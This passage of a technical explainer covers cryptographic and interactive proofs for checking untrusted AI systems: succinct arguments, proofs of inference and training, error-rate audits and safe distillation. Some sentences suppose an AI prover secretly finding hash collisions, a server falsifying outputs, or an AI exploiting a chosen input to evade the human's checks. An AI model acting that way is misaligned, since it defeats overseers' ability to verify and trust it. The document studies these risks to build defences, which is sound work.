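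Suppose the prover sends a single bit, and the verifier accepts true claims with probability at least c and false ones with probability at most s, where c is below 1 and s lies between c/2 and c² (for instance, c = 0.9 and s = 0.6). Goldreich and colleagues showed that the provable claims are then exactly those that have a statistical zero-knowledge proof, from which the verifier learns almost nothing except that the claim is true. In the proof about the two networks, for example, the verifier already knows which network it shuffled, so a correct answer tells it nothing more than that the claim is true. Satisfiability has no proof of this kind either, unless the hierarchy collapses.

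These theorems make it implausible that the proof could shrink to around log n bits for all formulas, but they do not rule out substantial reductions in length. For example, they set no minimum number of bits for a formula with a million variables. If the AI could prove that such a formula is satisfiable with 10,000 bits instead of a million, the table in the game argument would have about 2^10,000 entries, and a certificate that large would contradict none of the conjectures about polynomial time.

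Goldreich and colleagues also found a conditional limit on how far the number of messages can be reduced. Babai and Moran had shown that any proof with visible coins can use half as many messages if the messages may be longer. Repeating this a fixed number of times reduces the number of messages by any constant factor. To test whether greater reductions are possible, Goldreich and colleagues considered the claim that a formula with v variables has at most k satisfying settings. The sum-check protocol proves this in about v/log n messages by handling log n variables at a time. If far fewer messages of polynomial length were always enough, Babai and Moran's method could compress the proof into two messages with only 2^(o(v)) bits, where o(v) grows more slowly than v. Goldreich and colleagues consider this unlikely.

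All these limits on proofs of satisfiability assume soundness against provers with unlimited computing power. Kilian showed in 1992 that if suitable cryptographic hash functions exist, so do much shorter arguments, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power.

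## Short proofs that rely on cryptography

Kilian's argument works for every claim in NP, and also for a claim that a program running for a trillion steps produced a certain output. The prover has to do a lot of work but sends only around a hundred kilobytes.

### Checking a long proof in a few places

An ordinary proof can be wrong in just one place, which a verifier that checks only a few random places would almost certainly miss.

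Kilian's prover therefore rewrites its proof as a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), a longer string in which an error spreads to many positions, much as two strings that differ in one place become polynomials that differ at almost every point. The verifier reads a few randomly chosen positions and runs a simple test on them. If the claim is true, the correct string always passes, but if it is false, every string fails with some fixed probability.

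Suppose each test reads three positions and misses a false claim half the time. Then 33 tests read 99 positions, and the probability that they all miss a false claim is 2⁻³³, or about one in 8.6 billion. This holds however long the string is.

The prover first uses a hash function to commit to the whole string, which may have a trillion positions and so is too long to send. The verifier then asks for the values at 99 positions. Without the commitment, the prover could invent those values after seeing which positions the verifier chose.

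A hash function turns a string of any length into a short one, here of 256 bits. Two different inputs with the same output form a collision. Collisions must exist because there are more inputs than outputs, but a hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find one. A prover that has sent the hash of a string can't replace the string later, so the hash is a commitment.

A hash tree, which Ralph Merkle introduced in 1979, lets the prover prove the value at one position without sending the whole string, which a single hash of the string would require. The prover hashes the value at each position, then hashes neighbouring pairs of hashes, and so on until one hash remains, the root. To open a position, the prover sends its value and, for each level below the root, the hash that was paired with the one on the path from that position to the root. The verifier recomputes the path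 and compares the result with the root. If a prover could open one position to two different values, the two paths would start from different values and end at the same root. At some level, two different inputs would then have the same hash, which is a collision.

*Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments* (2021) sets out Kilian's protocol in roughly these steps:

1. The verifier chooses a collision-resistant hash function.
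2. The prover writes the PCP, builds a hash tree over it and sends the root.
3. The verifier tosses the coins for its tests and sends them to the prover.
4. The prover opens the positions that the coins select. The verifier accepts if every opening matches the root and the values pass the tests.

A tree of depth 40 has room for about 1.1 trillion positions. Each opening contains 40 hashes of 256 bits, or about 1.3 kilobytes, so 100 openings take 128 kilobytes. The paths merge near the root, so the prover can leave out about a fifth of the hashes.

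This saves little for a formula with a million variables, because a satisfying assignment takes only 125 kilobytes. It saves more on longer computations, because making the PCP a thousand times longer adds only ten levels to the tree, or 32 kilobytes for 100 openings.

### What happens if the prover can find collisions

*A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026) shows that the error of Kilian's protocol is at most the error of the PCP plus q times the probability that the prover breaks the commitment, where q is the number of positions the verifier reads.

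To prove such a bound, researchers imagine running the same prover many times with different coins and collecting the values it opens. Either these values form one string, which will usually fail the tests if the claim is false, or two of them contradict each other and reveal a collision. This reasoning is harder to apply when the prover runs on a quantum computer, because reading its answer can disturb its memory. *Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments* solved this problem for hash functions that meet a somewhat stronger requirement than collision resistance.

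A prover that can find suitable collisions can make the verifier accept any claim, even a false one. For each position, it finds two strings with the same hash, one that encodes a 0 and one that encodes a 1. It builds the tree, sends the root, waits for the verifier's coins, and then opens each position to whichever value passes the test. More tests wouldn't expose the cheating. Soundness therefore depends on collision resistance, though completeness doesn't, since an honest prover needs no collisions.

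Finding a collision for a 256-bit hash by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ evaluations, or about 11 billion years at 10²¹ evaluations per second. A flaw in the hash function's design is a more likely problem. Finding a collision for SHA-1, a once common function with 160-bit outputs, should have taken about 2⁸⁰ evaluations, but researchers found one in 2017 with about 2⁶³. An AI prover that is better at mathematics than anyone checking it may be the first to find the next flaw, and the checkers may not learn of it.

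### One message instead of a conversation

Micali removed the interaction from Kilian's protocol in 1994, using a method that Fiat and Shamir had developed for digital signatures. The prover hashes the claim together with the root and uses the result in place of the verifier's coins, so it can't know the coins before it fixes the root. It sends the root and the openings in a single message. Anyone can recompute the coins and check the proof, so unlike the record of an interactive proof, this message can convince people other than its original recipient.

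The prover can now make as many attempts as it likes in private. It can change an unimportant position of a false PCP, which gives a new root and new coins, and repeat this until the coins select positions that pass. With an error of 2⁻³³, it needs about 8.6 billion attempts, which is not many for a fast computer. To keep the overall risk at 2⁻⁴⁰ for a prover that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts, the error per attempt must therefore be 2⁻¹⁰⁴. In the example above, this takes 104 tests and 312 openings, or about 400 kilobytes.

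Collision resistance alone isn't enough to prove this method secure. Micali's analysis uses the random-oracle model, in which the hash function gives a fresh random output for every new input and the parties can only ask it for outputs. Real hash functions are fixed programs, so a proof in this model is good evidence of security but not a guarantee. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi showed in 1998 that some specially designed schemes are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function.

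### The least work a verifier can do with hashes

Almost all of the 128 kilobytes are hashes from the tree, and the verifier spends much of its time recomputing paths, so a better way to commit to a long string would be valuable. However, *Merkle Trees Minimize Verifier Complexity in the ROM* (Christ, Korten and colleagues, November 2026) showed that hash trees already minimise the number of hash evaluations, up to a constant factor.

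The result concerns schemes that commit to n bits and let the prover open one bit at a time. If the hash function accepts θ bits of input, the verifier must evaluate it on the order of log n / log θ times per opening. Christ and colleagues assume that:

- the verifier tosses no coins when it checks an opening
- the commitment is much shorter than the string, with at most on the order of n^ε bits for some ε below 1
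- n is large compared with the length of a hash
- the attacker may compute without limit but can query the random oracle only a polynomial number of times.

The bound also covers schemes that use an ordinary collision-resistant function only for its outputs, because a random oracle is at least as good.

The proof turns a commitment scheme into a way for Alice to send Bob a random n-bit string. Alice sends the commitment and some of her inputs to the hash function. For each position, Bob looks for an opening to 0 and one to 1. He will find one only for the correct bit, since otherwise he and Alice would have broken the commitment. If each opening uses only a few hash evaluations, Bob can find all the openings from a small set of inputs. Alice then sends fewer than n bits, which is impossible for a random string.

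This would fail if the openings had few inputs in common, because Alice would then have to send nearly all of them. Christ and colleagues rule this out. They show that if one opening is hard for Bob to find, then many openings with no shared inputs are exponentially harder to find, even for Alice, who chose the commitment.

With k evaluations per opening, Alice's message has at most about 5λ(kθ)ᵏ bits, where λ is the length of a hash. For 2⁴⁰ positions, 256-bit hashes and 512-bit inputs, this bound rules out only one or two evaluations per opening, while an ordinary hash tree uses 40. The theorem is about asymptotic growth and leaves room for improvement at practical sizes.

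Trees in which each node has more than two children match the bound, but Christ and colleagues also have to shorten the hashes to fit more of them into each input. With full 256-bit hashes, reducing the number of evaluations can increase communication. If each node has 16 children, a tree over 2⁴⁰ positions has 10 levels, compared with 40 for a binary tree, but an opening contains 15 neighbouring hashes per level, which increases its size from 1.3 to 4.8 kilobytes.

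Commitments based on algebra instead of hashing can have openings whose length doesn't depend on n. But some of them need a trusted party to set them up, and quantum computers may be able to break them. Christ and colleagues also cite a benchmark with 1,024 entries in which checking a hash tree was 400 times faster than checking an algebraic commitment.

### Proving which model gave an answer

A company that sells access to a language model could secretly use a cheaper one. To rule this out, the company can publish a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and attach a proof to each answer. The proof shows that the committed weights produce this answer from the client's prompt, and the client can check it without having the weights.

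Micali's method could do this in principle, but writing a general PCP for every step of a large model's computation would take too long. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, published in March 2026, describes a method that checks only a small part of the computation. The server commits to the values of all the model's neurons with a hash tree. The client then picks a random output neuron, a random neuron that feeds into it, and so on back to the prompt. For each neuron on this path, the server opens the value, the inputs and the weights, and the client checks that the value follows from the inputs and weights. Checking unconnected neurons works less well, because two similar models differ mainly in their later layers.

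For Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, the server needs 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the computation. The proof takes about 3.4 megabytes, and the client checks it in 12 milliseconds. The guarantee covers a server that runs a noticeably different model and commits to what that model actually computed. This guarantee is based on experiments rather than a theorem about neural networks. In one experiment on 25 test sequences, the original Llama-2-7B and its chat version differed measurably in every layer. The researchers also tried to forge values that would fit the committed weights, but no attempt came close on about 3.5 million paths.

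The protocol doesn't protect against arbitrary cheating by the server. If the server changes a single neuron in a layer of N neurons, a random path finds the change with probability at most 1/N. Llama-2 chooses each token (a word or part of a word) by scoring all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. A server can change the answer by falsifying one of these scores, and a random path has at most a 1 in 32,000 chance of catching it. Catching it with 99% probability would take about 147,000 paths, which at 3.4 megabytes each is far more data than the model. The protocol is better suited to catching a company that routinely substitutes models, because the client can check many answers and the company may face a penalty.

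Full zero-knowledge systems check every step and hide the weights. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes how they usually work. The server starts from the output and runs one sum-check protocol per layer. Each run reduces a claim about one layer's values to a claim about the previous layer's values at a random point. This leaves only claims about the prompt and the committed weights. The server proves the claims about the weights with a polynomial commitment, which fixes a polynomial and lets the server prove its value at a single point. Random masks keep these values from revealing anything about the weights. The design assumes that the server may cheat in any way its limited computing power allows and that the client knows the model's architecture.

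These guarantees require a lot of computation. Sanjaya and colleagues ran zkGPT, an earlier system, on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. For 64 tokens on a machine with 192 processor cores, generating a response took 95 milliseconds and proving it took 148 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. Their system is up to 6.84 times faster than zkGPT because it splits the model into parts and proves them in parallel, with a shared commitment to the values at each boundary.

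Newer systems handle much larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every step of an answer from Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, but doesn't hide the weights. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system from the AI company Anthropic that can prove the output of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters.

| System | Model | Proof size | Proving time | Hides the weights |
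|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight proofs | Llama-2-7B | 3.4 MB | 5.8 ms to commit | No |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 183 kB | 388 s | Yes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 101 kB | 148 s for 64 tokens | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8 MB | 111 tokens per second, in batches | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 141 MB | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | No |

The proving times come from different machines, so they are hard to compare. The figures for zkLLM, a system from 2024, come from the lightweight paper's comparison. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured only 33.6 seconds for zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 tokens, which was still 341 times as long as running the model. The proof size for zkGPT comes from *NanoZK* (2026).

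The proofs are short compared with the computation but not with the answer. At about 17 bits per token, an answer of 4,096 tokens takes 9 kilobytes, and Sable's proof is roughly 16,000 times longer. None of the proofs in the table would fit through a channel of a few thousand bits. Groth's 2016 proofs are much shorter, at less than 200 bytes for a computation of any length, but they need a trusted setup for each program, and the prover's work grows with the computation's length.

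### The model that the proof is about

Most of these systems prove claims about an altered version of the model rather than the one companies normally run. Language models use floating-point arithmetic, where the result can depend on the order of the additions, while a proof needs exact numbers. Sable therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only integers. It also has to keep every sum below its prime of about 2 billion, because a total that wraps round could hide a false step, just as a wrapped count could hide shared items in the disjointness protocols. The integer version's most likely next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions, so a client can't assume that the two versions perform equally well.

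*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, checks the original floating-point computation instead, using zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample of its parts. Under the default settings, a company can get just under half of the computation wrong in every answer without being caught. Song argues that real shortcuts, such as using a smaller model, would affect a larger share of the computation.

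The number of samples again depends on who chooses them. If the company derives them from a hash, it can retry in private, so Song requires 315 samples for a risk of 2⁻⁴⁰. If a random seed comes from outside the company, 153 samples are enough for a risk of 2⁻²⁰. Reducing the tolerated share of bad computation from half to a tenth raises the first number from 315 to 2,073.

Even a perfect proof of this kind shows only that the committed model produced the answer. The proof is equally valid whether the model writes a safe program or one with a security hole. Song explicitly excludes cases where the model itself cuts its reasoning short or an outside tool returns false information. A proof can still be useful to someone who has tested the committed model, because it shows that the model answering is the one they tested.

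An argument can also establish that an answer is correct, provided that a program can check it. For example, an AI could commit to a million-character program and prove that it passes 10,000 specified tests, without sending it. But nobody has a program that decides whether an answer is harmless. (Arguments about claims that depend on human judgement need further assumptions.)

### Proving how a model was trained

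A checker can also learn about a committed model by verifying how its owner trained it. Training makes many small updates to the weights, each using a batch of data, and proving every update cryptographically is usually too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) therefore certifies the outcome of training instead of each update.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) keeps a record of every training update and reruns a small sample. Each entry contains a hash of the data and short summaries of the training state before and after the update. It also contains a hash of the previous entry, so nobody can change an old entry without changing all the later ones. Once an entry is fixed, a hash determines whether its update is among the 1% that the system reruns. For a model with 2 billion parameters on two graphics processors, the method increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by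 at most 11%.

If rerunning an update always exposes a change, a trainer who falsifies 459 updates has about a 99% chance of being caught, while one who falsifies a single update has a 1% chance. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, the system caught nearly all attacks large enough to corrupt a model, but these attacks were spread evenly over the training run. A trainer who put all the forbidden data into a few updates would be much harder to catch.

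Rerunning an update doesn't always expose a change, because the system saves time by comparing only summaries of the weights and one randomly chosen weight. If a trainer finds a change that leaves the summary intact and affects 1,000 of 2 billion weights, a rerun has only a 1 in 2 million chance of detecting it. Liu and Sharma tried to construct such changes for a model with 100 million parameters, but comparing summaries exposed all of them, partly because computers round their results. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out better attacks.

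The chain of hashes prevents a trainer from altering the record later, as long as nobody can find collisions. It can't show that the entries were true when the trainer's computer wrote them. To check this, Liu and Sharma rely on a checking program that runs on the same computer, and they scramble its code to protect its secret keys. They assume the trainer can't extract the keys or modify the program. A cryptographic proof that the checking program ran correctly could replace this assumption, but would slow the system.

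## Claims about how often a model errs

A proof that a particular model wrote a program doesn't show whether the program works. Someone who wants to know that will usually ask how often the model makes mistakes. Suppose a company says that 30% of the programs its model writes to difficult specifications are faulty. An auditor can run the model and pay experts to inspect the programs, but can afford only a few hundred inspections. The company can afford many thousands, but has a reason to understate the error rate.

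### How far off a claim may be

A model's errors can be represented as a string with one bit for each possible specification, which is 1 if the model's program for that specification is faulty. The company claims that 30% of the bits are 1. No auditor can tell 30% from 30.0001% by reading a small part of the string, so the claim needs some leeway. In an interactive proof of proximity, completeness applies to strings within a distance ε_c of having the claimed property, and soundness applies to strings farther than ε_f from having it. The verifier may accept or reject strings between these limits.

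The difference g = ε_f − ε_c is the tolerance gap. If ε_c is one percentage point and ε_f is three, then g is two percentage points, or 0.02. For a claimed error rate of 30%, the auditor accepts if the true rate is between 29% and 31%, and rejects if it is below 27% or above 33%.

The auditor can often read less if the company sends more. Suppose the string has a million bits and the company states how many of them are 1. The company divides the string into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 bits and sends the count for each block, which takes about 10,000 bits. The auditor checks that the counts add up to the stated total, then reads a few random blocks in full. If the total is off by 2% of the string's length, at least 2% of the counts must be wrong, so the auditor has to read about 50 blocks, or 50,000 positions, for a fair chance of finding a wrong one. With blocks of 100 bits, the auditor would read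 only 5,000 positions, but the company would have to send 70,000 bits.

Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson showed in 2013 that a similar trade-off between positions read and bits sent is possible for every property that a parallel computer can decide very quickly. Their product is slightly more than n, so roughly √n of each is enough. Kalai and Rothblum showed in 2015 that, under a cryptographic assumption, a much better trade-off is impossible for some of these properties.

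### Fifty checks instead of 2,500

An error rate is easier to check than most properties because an auditor can estimate it from a random sample without help. The auditor needs on the order of 1/g² evaluations (scored runs of the model) to distinguish two rates that differ by g, however long the string is. Couteau and colleagues shift this work to the model's owner and leave the auditor with about 1/g evaluations. For g = 0.02, the owner runs about 2,500 evaluations and the auditor about 50, ignoring constant factors.

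In the spot-check baseline, the auditor names a random sample of about 1/g² inputs and the owner returns a score for each. If the average is too far from the claimed rate, the auditor rejects. Otherwise, it scores about 1/g of the outputs itself. To produce a false average, the owner has to misreport a share of the scores on the order of g, so the auditor will probably find a false one. The auditor can name the sample with a short random seed, but the owner's reply takes about 1/g² bits.

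The protocol that Couteau and colleagues propose replaces the list of scores with a single number, the count of faulty outputs in the sample. The auditor then questions the owner about this count. One way to do so is repeated halving, which they adapt from work by Aaronson, Gur, Rajgopal and Rothblum:

1. The auditor secretly picks one output from the sample.
2. The owner splits the sample in half and states the number of faulty outputs in each half. The auditor checks that both numbers are possible and that they add up to the count.
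3. The auditor reveals which half contains its pick, and the owner splits that half in the same way. They continue until one output is left, which the owner has by then declared faulty or sound.
4. The auditor scores this output and rejects if its score is different.

If the count is wrong, at least one of the halves has a wrong count. The owner must state both counts before it learns which half the auditor will follow, so it can't choose to put the error in the other half. On average, the error per output stays the same with every split. A count that is off by 0.5% of the sample therefore has at least a 0.5% chance of leading to a false score at the end, and the auditor repeats the procedure until it would almost certainly have found a false score.

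For g = 0.02 and at most a 10% chance of error, using the sample size from the proof, the owner evaluates about 74,000 outputs and the auditor about 600. The auditor would need to evaluate about 15,000 if it worked alone. The owner's help saves the auditor 96% of that work, but the owner does about five times as much work as the auditor would have done alone.

Repeated halving sends fewer bits than the spot check only if the gap g is small. It takes on the order of log²(1/g)/g bits. For g = 0.02, the owner sends about 138 bits in each of the 600 repetitions, or 83,000 in total, compared with 74,000 for the spot check. For g = 0.002, it sends about 1.5 million bits instead of 7.4 million. None of these totals would fit through a channel of a few thousand bits. For g = 0.02, each repetition also takes 17 rounds, although the parties can run the repetitions in parallel. Ignoring logarithms,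 a single-round version needs on the order of 1/g^(4/3) bits and auditor evaluations instead of 1/g, which for g = 0.02 is about 184 instead of 50.

Couteau and colleagues prove that the numbers of evaluations can't be much lower. An owner whose model has become worse can answer exactly as it would have for the old model. The auditor notices only if it evaluates an input on which the two models differ, which takes on the order of 1/g evaluations if their error rates are about g apart. The auditor and the honest owner together need on the order of 1/g² evaluations, because otherwise the auditor could play both parts and estimate the error rate from fewer evaluations than is statistically possible.

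An honest owner must also fail occasionally, because a random sample can be unrepresentative. If the error rate is well away from 0% and 100%, the two parties would have to evaluate a fixed share of all possible inputs to ensure that honest owners always succeed.

A claim that the model never fails is much easier to check. The auditor can try 114 random inputs without the owner's help and reject the claim at the first failure. If the model fails on 2% of inputs, this test has a 90% chance of catching it.

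### Generated inputs and real users

The auditor can use a seed to specify inputs only if a public program generates them. In that case, a public random value such as a lottery result can select the sample once the owner has fixed the model. The owner evaluates the sample once, and any number of auditors can then check the owner's claims. The owner can use the same sample for several criteria, such as correctness, security and speed. For 100 criteria, the owner needs about 166,000 outputs instead of 74,000. Each auditor still has to choose its own checks at random and keep them secret until the owner has answered.

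If the inputs have to come from real users, the auditor must collect on the order of 1/g² of them itself, however long it talks to the owner. This is because the owner could answer as if the users were different people with easier requests, and the auditor has only its own sample as independent evidence about them. The theorem's constant is small, so in the example the proven minimum is only about 170 inputs, while the protocol uses 74,000.

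The auditor also has to send these inputs to the owner, which takes 74 megabytes if each is 1,000 characters long. But the auditor scores only about 600 outputs, so the method is useful where inputs are cheap to collect and experts are expensive.

Auditing a model on generated inputs takes fewer resources, but the result applies only to inputs of that kind. Suppose the generated and real inputs differ by 5% in total variation distance (the largest difference between the two in any event's probability). If the audit puts the error rate between 27% and 33%, the rate among real users could be anywhere from 22% to 38%. The problem is worse for small groups. For a group that makes up 10% of the generated data, a difference of 1% can change the error rate by up to 22 percentage points. Couteau and colleagues' protocols don't measure this difference, and measuring it may take another large sample.

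The owner must also be unable to change the model after learning the sample. A commitment to the weights, together with a proof for each audited output, could prevent such a change. Couteau and colleagues leave connecting such methods with their audits to future work.

### When two graders disagree

Experts may disagree about whether a program is faulty. Suppose the auditor's grader and the owner's grader disagree on a share ρ of the outputs. Even an honest owner will fail some of the auditor's comparisons, so the auditor has to count the mismatches instead of rejecting at the first one. Apart from sampling error, mismatches occur at a rate of at most ρ if the owner is honest and at least g − ρ if the claim is false. The auditor accepts if the observed rate is at most g/2.

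This leaves a gap of η = g − 2ρ. The owner needs on the order of 1/η² evaluations and the auditor g/η². If g is 0.02 and the graders disagree on 0.5% of outputs, η is 0.01, so the owner needs 10,000 evaluations and the auditor 200, before constants. With the constants in the proof and a 10% chance of error, the auditor must score about 23,000 outputs. It would need about 60,000 to judge the same claim alone, so the owner's help now saves much less.

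If the graders disagree on 1% of outputs, the gap is zero. If they disagree on more than 1%, Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol works, whatever resources the two parties have, because the auditor could see the same outputs, scores and messages in a case it must accept and in a case it must reject.

Expert reviewers can easily disagree about one program in ten. The tolerance gap would then have to exceed 20 percentage points, which would make the audit nearly useless. But this limit applies to the error rate according to the owner's grader, which the protocol certifies. An auditor that cares only about its own grader's verdicts can score 15,000 outputs and ignore the owner's scores.

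### Whether a better model exists

The company might also claim that no model of the same type would do much better than 30%. Measuring the model's error rate can't confirm this, because the claim is also about all the other models. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) introduced PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification for such claims. The prover proposes a model from a given class. The verifier has some labelled examples (inputs with their correct answers) and must reject if the model's error exceeds that of the best model in the class by more than a small margin.

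A verifier needs fewer labelled examples if it has the prover label inputs and includes some whose labels it already knows. To estimate a model's error to within η this way, the verifier sends about 1/η² unlabelled inputs and needs about 1/η labelled examples that the prover can't recognise (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, *Refereed Learning*, 2026). For η = 0.02, this is 2,500 inputs and 50 examples, the same numbers as in the spot check.

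The savings can be larger if the prover can ask for the label of any input it chooses, while the verifier only receives random examples. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2024) studies functions that depend on only k of their n input bits. With a prover's help, the verifier can find a nearly optimal function of this kind from on the order of 2ᵏ random examples. For k = 10, that is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constant factors, whether n is a hundred or a million.

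A prover doesn't always help. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, for one class of functions, verifying takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. In *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (2024), Caro, Eisert and colleagues proved that in a wide range of tasks, a verifier with limited resources gains nothing from exchanging non-quantum messages with an untrusted prover. In many of these tasks, the verifier must decide whether an unknown object is a particular known one. A cheating prover can always answer as if the object were the known one, and the verifier could have worked out those answers itself.

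All these protocols convince one verifier at a time. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) gives a method for a developer to publish a single certificate that every user can check against their own data. It covers learning algorithms that make k queries about the data, such as how the average error would change if a weight increased slightly, where each query may depend on earlier answers. The certificate lists the k answers. If the algorithm is deterministic, the user reruns it with these answers to recover the queries, then checks that each answer is accurate to within τ on their own data.

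Someone who runs such an algorithm from scratch has to guard against overfitting, because the answers from a sample influence later questions about the same sample. The best methods need on the order of √k/τ² examples for k questions. A certificate fixes the questions and answers before the user's data comes in, so the user can check all of them on one sample of about log k/τ² examples. For a million questions, √k is 1,000 and log k is about 20. Ngo and Kim's method saves data but not communication, since the certificate for a million questions takes about 7 million bits if τ is 0.01.

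### Two provers who compete

Canetti and colleagues study a verifier that must choose the more accurate of two models. Finding the correct answer for even one input may require an expensive experiment, as with models that predict how proteins interact. The verifier gets help from two provers, at least one of which is honest, but it isn't told which.

The verifier sends both provers about 1/η² random inputs, and each prover reports the correct answers and the outputs of both models. If the reports are identical, they must be right, because one of the provers is honest. If they differ, the verifier checks one value on which they differ, by experiment if necessary, and trusts the prover that was right about it. The model the verifier chooses has an error at most about η higher than the better model's.

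For an accuracy or gap of 0.02, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Verifier sends | Prover sends | Verifier's own checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot check | a short seed | 2,500 scores | 50 |
| Protocol of Couteau and colleagues | a short seed and 50 random paths | counts along 50 paths | 50 |
| One prover labels the examples | 2,500 inputs | 2,500 labels | 50 |
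| Two competing provers | 2,500 inputs to each | labels and both models' outputs, from each | 1 |

Two provers can also compare models that almost never fail. Suppose one medical model errs on two inputs in a billion and another on three. A random sample of all inputs would almost never show a difference. Only the inputs on which the models disagree affect which is better, and a modest random sample of those is enough to decide, but they are hard to find.

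The verifier can use the provers to sample an input on which the models differ. It picks a random number k and asks for the k-th such input in alphabetical order. To check the reply, it needs to know how many such inputs come earlier. If the provers give different counts, the verifier can repeatedly have them split the range in half and count each half, then follow a half on which their counts differ. This leads to a single input, which the verifier can check itself.

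When each answer is either right or wrong and all d-bit inputs are equally likely, the chosen model's error is at most 1 + ε times that of the better model. The verifier checks the correct answer for one input and exchanges about (1 + 1/ε²) times a fixed power of d bits with the provers. With a single prover, it would need the correct answer for almost every possible input. For more general measures of error and other distributions of inputs, the chosen model's error is at most 3 + ε times that of the better model.

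The honest prover may have to examine all 2ᵈ inputs. Canetti and colleagues show that a general method can't avoid exponential work, assuming that problems such as satisfiability require it. The guarantee also fails if both provers give the same false value, because the verifier doesn't check values on which they agree. Two copies of the same AI might do this without coordinating, by making the same mistake. Even the better of two models may still err often.

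### A model with one bad input

An audit of error rates can't rule out rare disasters. If a model is wrong on only one of 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, its error rate is practically zero, but that error could be disastrous.

In a game between a human and an AI, the human has a trusted source of yes-or-no answers, t, such as a panel of experts, which is too slow for everyday use. The AI builds a fast model f that should always give the same answers as t. A wrong answer would be catastrophic on one randomly chosen n-bit input, x*. The AI knows x* when it builds f, but the human doesn't.

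During a test phase, the human can test f, query t and talk to the AI. After that, t is no longer available. For each new input, the human has a short exchange with the AI and then either uses f's answer or flags the input as doubtful. The human must flag x* if f is wrong on it. If f is perfect and the AI is honest, the human may flag at most 1% of inputs.

Testing f on random inputs doesn't help, because the AI can make it wrong on x* alone. But the human can win with a probability above 98% for large n if t belongs to a known family of functions that computers can evaluate quickly and describe in n² bits each. The method, which theorists call safe distillation, compares f with all the functions that t could still be:

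1. The human asks t about n³ random inputs. Let B be the set of all functions in the family that agree with t on every one of them.
2. The AI states how many functions B contains and proves it with an interactive proof.
3. For each new input x, the AI has to prove that more than 99% of the functions in B give the same answer as f. If it can't, the human flags x.

If a function differs from t on at least 1/n of all inputs, the chance that it agrees with t on all n³ random inputs is only about e^(−n²). The family has at most 2^(n²) functions, so B is very unlikely to contain any that differ from t this often. The functions in B are therefore nearly always right, and on most inputs at least 99% of them agree with t. Because x* was chosen at random, it is very likely to be one of those inputs. In that case, if f is wrong on x*, at most 1% of B agrees with f there, and the AI's claim is false.

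To check the claim in step 3, the human uses Goldwasser and Sipser's protocol for proving that a set is large. Suppose B contains 2²⁰ functions. The human picks a random hash function that assigns one of 2¹⁷ values to each function in B, picks one of these values at random, and asks the AI for a function in B that has this hash value and agrees with f on x. If 99% of B agrees with f on x, about eight functions fit on average, and the probability that at least one fits is at least 87%. If only 1% agrees, this probability is at most 8%.

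The human computes the hash value of the AI's function and checks that the function agrees with f on x and with all of t's recorded answers. Repeating this several times makes errors rare. The AI has to prove the size of B first because the human chooses the number of hash values to match it. If the AI could understate the size, the human would use too few hash values and mistake a small set for a large one.

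Seeing the hash function doesn't help the AI cheat, because it can't add functions to the set. The human can therefore send all the random choices during the test phase, and the AI only has to send one message for each new input.

The theorem depends on x* being drawn at random. The distribution doesn't have to be uniform, but the human's test inputs must come from the same one. If the AI or an attacker chooses x*, the method can fail. Suppose t makes an exception for one rare input that the human never tests, and nearly all the functions in B lack this exception. The AI can leave it out of f and still truthfully prove that more than 99% of B agrees with f.

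An honest AI also needs unrealistic computing power. The proof bounds the share of flagged inputs by 100/n, so getting that bound down to 1% requires n to be at least 10,000. The AI then has to count the functions in B among as many as 2^100,000,000 candidates, and the human has to ask t a trillion questions.

Gur and colleagues found that PAC verification becomes trivial if honest provers have unlimited power, because the verifier then needs only a constant number of labelled examples for any class of functions. The human's ability to win the game may therefore reflect the power of the prover more than the prospects for real AI systems.

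Finally, the human must stay in contact with the untrusted AI for as long as f is in use. They exchange few messages, but each describes a whole function, which takes 100 million bits for n = 10,000. The human must also compare this function with a trillion recorded answers, or have the AI prove that they match. If the AI stops replying, the human has to flag every input and can no longer use the model.

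## Tasks that depend on human judgement, with one AI or two

The safe distillation method works only if the human's trusted source belongs to a known family of functions that computers can evaluate. A panel of experts doesn't meet this condition, because people can question the experts but nobody can write a program that produces their answers. Theorists model such a source as an oracle, and most of the proof systems described so far don't work for claims about computations that consult one.

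### Why standard proofs break down

Suppose an AI drafts a contract and claims that a lawyer would accept it. A program defines acceptance by putting a series of questions to the lawyer, such as whether clause 17 is fair, and combining the answers into a verdict.

At the end of the sum-check protocol, the verifier must calculate the value of a polynomial at a random point without the prover's help. Alice could do this for disjointness because she had her whole set. If the polynomial encodes the lawyer's answers, its value at a random point is a weighted sum of the answers to all possible questions. The lawyer can answer individual questions but can't give this value directly, so the verifier would have to ask every question to calculate it. Kilian's argument has a similar gap, because its tests check that each step of a computation follows from earlier steps, and no formal rule determines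 whether a clause is fair.

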